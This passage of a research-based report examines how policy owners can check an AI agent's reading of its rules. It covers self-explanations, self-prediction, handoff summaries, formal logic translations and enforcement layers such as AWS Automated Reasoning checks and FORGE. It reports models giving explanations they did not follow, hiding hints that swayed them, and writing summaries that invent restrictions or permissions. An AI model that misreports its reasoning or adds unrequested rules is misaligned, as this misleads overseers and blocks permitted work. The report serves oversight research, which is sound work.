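| "Basic economy tickets do not allow flight changes, but customers may pay for a higher cabin." | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 |
| "What counts is the class of the ticket at the time of the request." | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| "An upgrade never lifts the ban on changes." | 11 of 20 | 55% | −0.15 / 0.30 = −0.50 |

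A real test would need more than 20 cases. If the better explanation changed only four predictions, all four would change in the same direction about one time in eight by chance alone.

### Reasons for single decisions

Mayne and colleagues applied their score to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven public datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit, and explained each answer. Five other models then predicted how the first 18 would answer related questions that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age.

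Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. The models' inconsistent answers account for only part of this shortfall. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, but the actual predictors reached 36% with the model's explanations.

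Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that its principle was not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The owner of a conduct code who saw only the first explanation would have approved a neutral principle that the model did not follow.

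Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models. Most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could work out from the question and answer.

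*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar before-and-after test in which some of the predictors were people. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model reports an influence that the experimenter has planted. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2,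 the highest. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Models were especially unlikely to acknowledge hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%) or to consistency (35.5%). Customer service agents often face pressure from a customer's opinion. If a customer's insistence leads the agent to approve a borderline refund, the agent may still cite only the condition of the goods as its reason.

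Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because hints mislead newer models less often. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Prediction tests don't have this problem, but they measure average performance, and an owner may care most about the rare cases where the reason is badly wrong.

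### Descriptions of a general rule

Restating a rule is more ambitious than giving a reason for a decision, because the restatement has to cover cases the agent hasn't seen. To test whether models can describe their own rules, researchers have trained models on examples that follow a rule and then asked them to state it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to seek or avoid risk, and the models could describe this tendency even though the training examples contained no description of it.

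Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method to numerical weights. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between apartments based on five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight that determined how much it counted for or against an apartment, and the training data never stated these weights. The researchers then compared the weights each model reported with the weights its new choices implied.

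The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before the training, the models could hardly guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 and also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

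This is good evidence that models can put some of a learned rule into words, but a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own workings, since training on a preference could, as a side effect, produce a habit of describing it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to settle such questions by checking whether the decision and the report share a computation inside the network.

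A model can also follow a rule that it fails to list. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of answers that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the trained models which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would use, they named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average, compared with 0.48 before this training.

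Agarwal also reports that the model did better on particular dishes. Its answers about what it would use in a dish correctly predicted whether it later left out each banned ingredient 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often it left out that ingredient overall. This would suggest asking agents about cases instead of rules. But the 87.8% figure should be treated with caution, because the model left out garlic only 19% of the time in that part of the experiment, which can't be true of a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90% of its answers.

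The most discouraging results come from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar used nine behavioural evaluations, two of them built from τ²-bench, to measure how often 12 model configurations misbehaved under different conditions. For example, an evaluation might measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, with school subjects as the conditions. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

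| Question put to the model | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| How often would you do this, given a description of the situation? | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| How often would capable AI agents in general do this, after seeing the exact test questions? | 0.28 |

Asking models to predict what AI agents in general would do worked at least as well as asking them about themselves, and it removed much of their bias in their own favour. Given only a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. On the two τ²-bench evaluations, where models differ most from one another and so have the most to reveal about themselves, predictions from a description had correlations of 0.01 and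 0.08. Those two tests are hard because even a model given the exact task sees only the start of the conversation.

These experiments studied behaviour that the experimenters had trained into the model or that it already had, whereas an agent with a refund policy in its prompt can read that policy. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) come closer to this situation in *The Quine Test*. They gave models an explicit policy of about 150 words on what to prefer, and asked each model to describe itself while following it. They gave the description to a different model and measured how far its choices moved towards those of the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choices moved by 0.185, almost as far as when the second model received the policy itself (0.198). When models described their ordinary preferences, without any policy, the descriptions brought no gain on average.

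An agent's restatement should therefore usually be accurate where the policy is clear. Where the policy doesn't settle a case, the agent relies on habits from training, which models describe much less reliably. In the airline example, the ban on changes comes from the policy, but the belief that an upgrade lifts it comes partly from the model. The restatement is therefore most trustworthy about the ban, which the manager already knew about.

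### Summaries that add rules

Agents also write restatements that no policy owner asked for. During compaction, the step that lost Yue's instruction to wait, the model may summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the opposite error, in which a summary adds a restriction or permission that nobody gave.

Chu gave small open models invented office and programming tasks. For each task, a ledger recorded which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. At some point the model had to write a handoff summary. A fresh run of the same model, the successor, then continued the task with only the system prompt and the summary. A program flagged suspicious sentences, and two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 checked them against the ledger.

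On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an unsupported restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, contained an unsupported permission. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program did not flag. In one example, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned only the approval, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs.

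Chu tested whether the false sentences caused the behaviour by restoring each session to the moment of the summary and replacing those sentences with neutral filler.

| False sentence | Successor's behaviour | Original summary | With neutral filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, two replay sets combined | Acts without authority | 24 of 120 runs | 7 of 120 runs |
| Permission, later replay set | Acts without authority | 17 of 48 runs | 11 of 48 runs |
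| Restriction, planned test | Asks for confirmation | 126 of 148 runs | 119 of 148 runs |
| Restriction, follow-up test | Asks for confirmation | 121 of 156 runs | 106 of 156 runs |

The evidence that false permissions matter is fairly good, although Chu decided to combine the two replay sets only after seeing the results. The evidence on restrictions is weak. The difference in the planned test could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the follow-up depended heavily on a few tasks. Many of these successors also had a real reason to ask, because the summary didn't specify which target they were allowed to use.

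Chu prevented most of the invented restrictions by changing one sentence in the system prompt. He replaced the vague "Some actions need approval" with a sentence explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The fix suits organisations that write down all their approval requirements, but where some are unwritten, it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

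The models in this study are small and the tasks artificial, so the rates may not carry over to commercial agents. But Chu cites an OpenAI report of the same pattern during training, in which a model followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. An ordinary explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't match the agent's behaviour. A handoff summary helps produce that behaviour, so a false summary can become an accurate description of what the agent does next. Policy owners have good reason to read these summaries and to ask for the source of every sentence about what the agent is allowed to do.

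### Asking why the agent did one thing and not another

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. For example, a customer who asks why an airline refused a change wants to know what prevented the airline from allowing it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that answers such questions by trying out the alternative.

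Their agent schedules hospital nurses using 20 policies written in a logical language. Breaking a policy adds penalty points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three, and understaffing a shift adds five plus the number of missing nurses. The agent looks for the timetable with the lowest total.

Suppose a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that Zelda can't have that day off and reruns the scheduler. The new timetable breaks the policy that Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday. The program looks up an English sentence for that policy and gives it as the reason.

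This approach has a big advantage over asking a language model. The rules that produced the timetable also produce the explanation, so the two can't diverge as a model's behaviour and self-description can. The explanation can still contain mistakes, because programmers write the English sentence for each rule by hand and nothing checks that it matches the rule. For example, Zelda's wish for Saturdays is only a preference, but the user reads that the agent "must" schedule it.

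In a second example, the user asks why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. With Howard forced into that shift, the scheduler couldn't finish its search, so the program stopped the search and used the latest timetable found. In that timetable, another nurse, Yanni, lost a preferred shift. The explanation given to the user is that all possible schedules would violate a policy, but the unfinished search had not established this.

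Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one understandable at first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's. Participants reported how well they understood, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have noticed the overstatement in Howard's case.

A language model has no list of rules that a program can rerun in this way. It can write a contrastive explanation, but this is only a prediction about its own behaviour. Suppose the airline's agent writes that it refused a flight change because the customer had upgraded a minute ago, and that it would have agreed if the upgrade had been last month. A tester can check this by running the same conversation with the earlier date. A contrastive explanation is easier to check than a restatement because the tester knows which detail to change.

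### Inferring the rule from decisions

The remaining approach infers the agent's interpretation from its decisions, without using the agent's own account. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* for annotators, the people or models who label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Annotators often reach different verdicts from the same instructions, and the researchers wanted to know what rule each one was actually applying.

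They first had a model list 483 concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition. Software then marked which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. Finally, they fitted a simple rule to each annotator's labels. One version adds up a weight for each concept, and another has the form "unsafe if the text contains both A and B, or if it contains C". The concepts record only what is in the text, so that differences between the rules reflect differences in judgement.

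For five language models, the inferred rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels on one dataset and 74% to 80% on another, which is respectable for such simple rules. But on the second dataset, the rules built from "and" and "or" caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the models had labelled unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues also tested the method on differences they had created. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly relied on drug-related concepts for the first copy and weapon-related concepts for the second. In another test, they edited texts to remove the concepts that an inferred rule relied on. The annotator's verdict then matched the rule's new prediction in most cases, which suggests that the rules reflected more than coincidences.

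The method revealed that some human raters had misread their instructions, without anyone asking them to explain their decisions. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response in a set of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The inferred rules showed that some raters had marked conversations as unsafe when the user wrote something harmful and the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, a point the instructions left unclear.

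The method does not require the agent to describe its own rule accurately, which is useful because models predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same behavioural records they had shown to the models under test. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with those models' behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

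An inferred rule can only use distinctions that someone recorded. If the airline's analyst records the class of each ticket but not the customer's purpose, no inferred rule will include purpose, even if it affects the agent's decisions. An inferred rule can also be wrong about rare cases and still match nearly all of the agent's decisions. Suppose 1,000 recorded requests include four in which a customer upgraded and then asked for a change. A rule that gets only those four wrong still matches 99.6% of the agent's decisions.

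### The regress objection

Sceptics can object that any explanation in words, even a faithful one, needs interpretation just as the policy does. If the manager can't tell how the agent interprets "cannot be modified", the manager may not be able to tell how it interprets the words it uses to explain that phrase either. Asking the agent to explain its explanation only produces more text to interpret.

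*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. It studies constitutions, here meaning short lists of principles that a model writes to explain why people preferred some chatbot answers to others. One way to use a constitution to predict preferences between new pairs of answers is to give a language model the whole list and let it choose. Another is to apply each principle separately and take a majority vote. With the same principles, the two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

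The list of principles doesn't include a way to combine them. If one favours accuracy and another brevity, a reader has to decide which matters more, and the language model makes that choice without showing it. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution explains decisions only together with whatever applies it.

The 73% figure compares a language model with a vote that counts all relevant principles equally, and the principles came from an automatic search for patterns in people's choices. It doesn't measure how often two readers of a refund policy would disagree. Another of their results is more relevant to the regress objection. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. But a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time on repeated runs, so about 19 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would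 have occurred even if the same model had judged both times.

Rewriting weak principles also helps a little. Clifford and colleagues showed a model examples where such principles had succeeded and failed, then had it rewrite them. Together with an early filter for poor principles, this raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote from 73% to 78%.

The best reply to the objection is that the regress stops at verdicts on specific cases. "This customer upgraded this morning and may now change the flight" leaves very little to interpret, and the manager can compare it directly with the verdict the airline wants. A restatement can also be ambiguous as long as it lets this manager predict what this agent will do, which the prediction test can measure.

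The experiment by Babu and colleagues supports this reply but also shows its limit. On their scale, the choices of one model on two runs match at 0.979, and those of unrelated models match at about 0.89. Giving a second model a list of the first model's answers to the 110 test questions raised the match to between 0.955 and 0.960. No self-description of ordinary preferences came close. But lists of answers to other questions brought no gain on average, so the answers helped little beyond the questions they covered.

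A manager therefore needs the general wording to predict how the agent will handle new cases, and the agent's verdicts on particular cases to check that wording. The value of the check depends on which cases the manager sees.

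## Translating the rule into logic that can be checked

A formal translation restates a rule in a logical or policy language that a program can evaluate. An explanation in words can leave unclear whether an upgrade lifts the ban on flight changes, but a program that evaluates a formula for the ban must give an answer. Language models can now draft these formulas, work that used to require specialists. The policy owner still needs to know whether the formula matches the written rule and whether the agent follows it.

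### One clause, step by step

The airline's rules on changing flights are short enough to translate in full. A person or a language model might translate them as follows.

1. Split the text into atomic requirements, each with a single condition. Here there are four: no change if the ticket is basic economy, no change of origin, no change of destination, and no change in the type of trip.
2. Name the variables. The formulas need names for the facts they test, such as `Cabin` and `SameOrigin`.
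3. Write the rules in the formal language. The lines below are in the style of Datalog, a logical language that programmers first developed for querying databases. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
Deny(a) :- FlightChange(a), Cabin(a, "basic economy").
Deny(a) :- FlightChange(a), not SameOrigin(a).
Deny(a) :- FlightChange(a), not SameDestination(a).
Deny(a) :- FlightChange(a), not SameTripType(a).
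```

4. Link each line to its source. The first line comes from the sentence on basic economy, and the other three come from the sentence on other tickets.
5. Translate the formulas back into ordinary words without looking at the original. The result, the back-translation, might be: "Refuse to change flights if the cabin is basic economy. Refuse any change of flight that alters the origin, the destination or the type of trip."
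6. Compare the back-translation with the original text.

The comparison finds no error here, but the translator has settled a disputed question, perhaps without noticing, by counting only the current class. `Cabin` is the cabin in the reservation record at the time of the request. If the customer upgraded a minute ago, the record shows economy, none of the four lines applies, and the change goes through. The logic would need another variable, such as `CabinAtPurchase`, to count the class first bought, and one for the customer's purpose to block every way around the ban.

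Missing variables are a common problem. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system that translates written requirements into a logic of events over time, identifies gaps in vocabulary as the main limitation in translating driving law.

The formula does have one advantage over a restatement, because anyone can run it on the upgraded ticket and see the verdict without asking a model what it meant.

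### Coverage and faithfulness to the text

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) defines two checks that a translation should pass before anyone relies on it.

- Coverage: at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the text.
- Faithfulness: the requirements that a formal rule claims to encode justify that rule.

A translation that left out the line about the type of trip would fail on coverage, and one that added a line refusing all changes on the day of departure would fail on faithfulness. The links between rules and source sentences make both checks easier, because a reviewer can look for any rule or sentence that has no link.

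Faithfulness here means that the formula matches the text, not that it matches the agent's behaviour. The four lines above pass both checks and would still pass if `CabinAtPurchase` replaced `Cabin`, although the verdict on an upgraded ticket would change. Palumbo and colleagues note that a failed check may point to an ambiguity in the policy as well as to a translation error, but the ambiguity in this example doesn't cause a failure.

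### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates a company's policy into logic and compares a chatbot's answers with it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. The service splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Each variable has a description in ordinary language.

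The owner can read the rules in the logical language or in structured English. A program generates the English from fixed templates, so no language model can embellish it. But the owner can realistically read every rule only if the policy is short. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

The service therefore also offers two kinds of test, and AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes both. The first kind, generated scenarios, tests only the rules. The service generates situations that the rules allow and shows them to the owner, starting with those most likely to be wrong. The owner accepts or rejects each one. In one example, a policy grants parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months, but a scenario shows an eligible employee with only three months of service. The owner rejects the scenario and explains why in ordinary words. The service then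 proposes changes to the rules, which the owner can review and accept.

Question-and-answer tests cover the whole process. The owner writes a question a user might ask, an answer the chatbot might give, and the expected result. Language models translate the exchange into a claim and a set of premises, which are facts about the case. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then checks the claim against the rules. The table shows the main findings, with invented examples that use the airline's four formulas.

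| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | A customer with basic economy asks to change flights, and the chatbot refuses |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | The same customer asks, and the chatbot agrees |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has mentioned | A customer with economy asks, and the chatbot agrees without asking about the destination |
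| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | The customer describes one ticket as both basic economy and business class |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about how to translate the exchange | A customer who has upgraded asks, and the models record different classes |
| No translation | The rules have no variables for the subject | The customer asks about bringing a dog |

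In the standard configuration, three models translate the exchange, and all three translations have to agree. If they don't, the service shows two that conflict and a situation in which they differ. For the upgraded ticket, this could alert the owner to the ambiguity in the policy. But if the only variable is `Cabin` and its description is "current cabin", the three models will probably all record economy, and the service will report no ambiguity.

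### Telling a wrong rule from a wrong translation

A failed test can mean that a rule is wrong or that the models mistranslated the question or answer. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends checking the translation first. If a question mentions two years of service but the finding lists the employee's tenure as 2 months, the translation is wrong, and the variable's description should explain how to convert years to months. If the finding lists 24 months and the result is still unexpected, the fault is in the rules, and the finding shows which ones. A scenario that the owner rejects also indicates a problem with the rules, because it has no question or answer to translate.

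When a policy has overlapping variables, such as one for tenure and another for months of service, the models may assign the same phrase to different variables. Merging the two fixes this.

The documentation's own example contains an error. The policy grants leave to employees with "12+ months of tenure", but the corrected rule requires more than 12 months, so an employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the policy but not under the rule. The English sentence that accompanies the rule also has "more than 12 months", so comparing it with the formula would not reveal the error, but testing the rule on an employee with exactly 12 months would.

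Sometimes the policy itself is unclear. An and colleagues had a person refine the translation of the refund policy of Ryanair, a European airline. Under the policy, passengers may get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it isn't clear whether this applies to those who decide to travel anyway. It also isn't clear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Only the airline can answer these questions.

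The automatic translation also mishandled exceptions. The document first rules out refunds for people who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The translation turned both into unconditional rules, so when someone tested a denied-boarding case, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules.

The refinement took several person-hours. In a set of 62 tests, the service approved two wrong answers before the refinement and none after it. The share of correct answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the refinement, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

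AWS also offers a function that automatically resolves ambiguities by rewriting the descriptions of variables, subject to the owner's approval. If the ambiguity comes from the policy, approving a new description amounts to making a policy decision, even though it looks like technical maintenance.

An and colleagues also tested the service on a larger set of 563 questions and answers, using translations that nobody had corrected. They ran each example three times, and the service approved ten wrong answers in 1,689 decisions. They report this as 99.4% soundness, meaning the share of all decisions that are not approvals of wrong answers. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so the share of correct answers approved also matters, and it was only 14.9%. This caution may suit a bank that can send the remaining answers to a person. Because the evaluation scored answers, not rules, a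 policy owner can't learn from it how many of the translated rules are right.

### How often translations go wrong

Research on access control provides more direct evidence. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave Claude 372 written access rules to translate into Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, Claude produced code for only 77 of them. All 77 compiled as well-formed code, but some did not do what the rules required.

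| Error | Single prompt | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition without an active rule to deny the action | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Missing condition on ownership | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| Missing condition on status | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

These percentages rest on very few rules. With five failures in eight, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

The errors also differ in seriousness. Many of the faulty prohibitions only made refusal the default, which still blocks the action unless another rule permits it. A missing ownership condition does harm immediately, because a rule that patients may view their own records becomes a rule that they may view any patient's records.

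In the structured process, Claude first splits each rule into parts, such as the person, the action and the condition, and then writes code using a fixed list of names. A program also searches the original text for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing. The perfect scores on ownership and status are therefore partly due to checks that target these errors. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy have not yet added similar checks for other conditions, such as "during business hours".

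The structured process produced code that passed all the automatic tests for 50.3% of the 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of its failures were refusals to translate, which are at least visible. But the process splits each rule into parts and generates both the code and the tests from them, so if it overlooks a condition at that step, both may lack it.

General policy documents are even harder. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) present Policy→Tests, a system they built to extract rules from documents and record their conditions, exceptions and requirements in separate fields. They compared its output with rules that human annotators extracted. The system found at least one rule in 55% of the relevant passages from the EU's AI Act and 76% of those from the US health privacy rules, with two other documents in between. This measure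 is generous because one passage can contain several rules.

In a separate comparison of several versions of the system, the extracted conditions scored at most 0.44 for similarity to the annotators' conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recurring errors included dropping qualifiers, misreading nested exceptions, and failing to distinguish "may", "should" and "shall", which to a policy owner mean a permission, a recommendation and a duty.

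The same rule can be written correctly in many ways, so a similarity of 0.44 does not mean that most conditions were wrong. For example, in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report a system whose output matched an annotator's rules exactly for 44.5% of sentences but expressed 95.7% of the sentences without a serious error.

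### Translating back and comparing

Habib and colleagues used back-translation to look for the remaining errors. They took 714 sentences about access from public software documents, including some for a health record system and a university course registration system. A language model fills in a template for each sentence, and a program converts the template into formal rules. Another program, given only the rule, writes it as an English sentence. A language model then checks whether the original sentence states that rule, and a person reviews any mismatch.

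To test the comparison, the researchers planted 650 errors in existing translations, such as a wrong person, a wrong action, or a permission in place of a prohibition. The comparison found 94.6% of them. It also flagged 2.3% of correct permissions, a tolerable rate of false alarms.

The system's own translations contained serious errors in 31 of the 714 sentences. The full check found 26 of these errors and sent a total of 75 sentences to a person. But 18 of the 31 errors were of one type, in which the translation expressed a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing contains another. The full check found 17 of those, mostly through simple programmed checks, and nine of the other 13.

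The check did worst on lost conditions, missing three of the four translations that had dropped one. None of the 650 planted errors removed a condition, so the 94.6% figure doesn't cover the kind of omission that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found in Rego. Such omissions are hard to notice because the shortened rule still resembles the original. A reader who isn't checking for the deadline could accept "students may register" as a fair account of "students may register until registration closes".

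*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) compares formulas instead of sentences. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife laws, using two models. At first, the formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules. When a model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and repaired it, agreement rose to between 79% and 95%.

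Agreement is useful evidence that a translation is right, but it isn't proof. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version will omit it, and so will the second formula. The solver then correctly reports that two incomplete formulas are equivalent. Across all the configurations, a separate language model classified the English version as contradicting the original or unrelated to it for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed, and for 29% of the others. These figures are rough because that model is unreliable on legal text.

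Every repair method failed on the same 26 rules. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing vocabulary, nested combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, and thresholds that depend on another fact. Refund policies contain many exceptions and thresholds.

Translating the logic back into English can also introduce errors. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access policies fluently but don't reason about their meaning precisely enough. Their tool uses a language model to simplify an exact description of the requests a policy allows. It then uses counting to measure how closely the simplified version matches the policy, and returns to the exact description if the match is too poor.

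None of these methods detects an error when the translator and the checker misread the text in the same way. Habib and colleagues first used the same model for both tasks, and when they added a model from another company as a second checker, the number of missed errors fell only from five to four. In Cao's audit of the airline policy, GPT-5 and Mistral's model both treated the upgrade route as permitted. If one of them translated the policy and the other checked the result, the check would probably not warn an owner who wanted to forbid that route.

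### When the formula governs the agent

The main objection to formal displays is that a formula shows how the translator read the rule, and the agent may read it differently. This applies even to a perfect translation. Suppose the airline's manager approves the four lines above, under which an upgrade lifts the ban. If the agent works from the original prose and runs on Kimi, which in Cao's audit interpreted the ban as still applying after an upgrade, it will refuse the change anyway.

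The problem remains even when the same model is both translator and agent, because the model may handle a clause differently when translating it in isolation than when applying it in a long conversation with an insistent customer.

The force of the objection depends on what the organisation does with the formula.

| Use of the formula | What it shows the owner about the agent |
|---|---|
| As documentation | How the translator has read the rule |
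| As extra text in the agent's prompt | Text that the agent still has to interpret |
| As a check on the agent's answers | Which answers the check should stop |
| As a block on the agent's actions | Which actions the agent can't carry out |

An and colleagues have some evidence that formulas supplied as extra text have some influence on a language model's decisions but do not determine them. They gave their extracted rules to models that had to judge whether an answer was correct. The models approved 29.0% of correct answers when given only the original document, 24.7% when given only the rules, and 34.2% when given both. With both, they also approved slightly more incorrect answers.

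The objection is weakest when decisions come directly from the formula. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a language model drafts rules, automatic checks test them, and a person adopts them. The rules can then stay executable instead of becoming text in a prompt.

Palumbo and colleagues built such a system for agents, called FORGE. It intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, gathers the relevant facts and evaluates Datalog rules. If the rules yield a denial, FORGE blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. The researchers translated the benchmark's airline and shop policies into Datalog and tested three models with the original policies still in their prompts. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. However, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro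 on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

Because the agents kept the prose, two readings operated at once. An action takes place only under this condition:

action happens = agent attempts it and formula permits it

The formula therefore accurately shows what the agent can't do, but it doesn't fully predict the agent's behavior, because the agent can still refuse a request that the formula would allow. This gives a manager strong assurance against unwanted refunds but little against wrongful refusals. In the version that Palumbo and colleagues tested, the rules also didn't cover the agent's final written reply, so the agent could still misstate the policy to a customer.

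Even the assurance about prohibited actions depends on the facts entered into the formula. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, so the system has to work out from the conversation whether the customer did. A rule against upgrading in order to change a flight would similarly need a fact about the customer's purpose. The formula is exact, but the system has to interpret the conversation to supply these facts. A display should show the owner how it does so, along with the formula.

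The engine that enforces a formula may also ignore part of it. Habib and colleagues exported their rules to the Policy Machine, an access control program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program can't evaluate conditions such as "before registration closes", and their ordinary export kept these only as comments. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions were broader in practice than the policy allowed, even though the back-translated sentences included the conditions. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions and passes them to another program to check.

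Enforcement also applies a translator's mistakes to every case. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later law article, attributes errors of this kind in benefits systems more often to mistakes and inattention than to intent. Colorado also repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food assistance, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). That sum doesn't measure the cost of the miscoded rules, because county workers may have caused many of the errors when they copied data by hand between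 screens.

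## Finding cases on which two readings disagree

The third premise of the argument for displays is that they show the situations where a misreading matters. A policy manager could review the cases of hundreds of customers who have never changed cabin without learning which reading of the airline's ban on flight changes the agent follows. Someone has to choose cases on which the readings disagree, and a program can do this if the readings are written as formulas.

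### Distinguishing cases and counterexamples

A distinguishing case is a concrete situation where two readings of the same rule give different verdicts. A counterexample is a concrete situation where a reading gives a verdict the rule's owner rejects.

Finding a counterexample requires knowing what the owner wants, but a program can find a distinguishing case from the two readings alone, before anyone has spoken to the owner. The readings give opposite verdicts on that case, so unless the owner can't decide, the owner's verdict will contradict one reading and make the case a counterexample to it. The owner's verdict on an ordinary case may agree with both readings and so rule out neither.

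### Eight tickets

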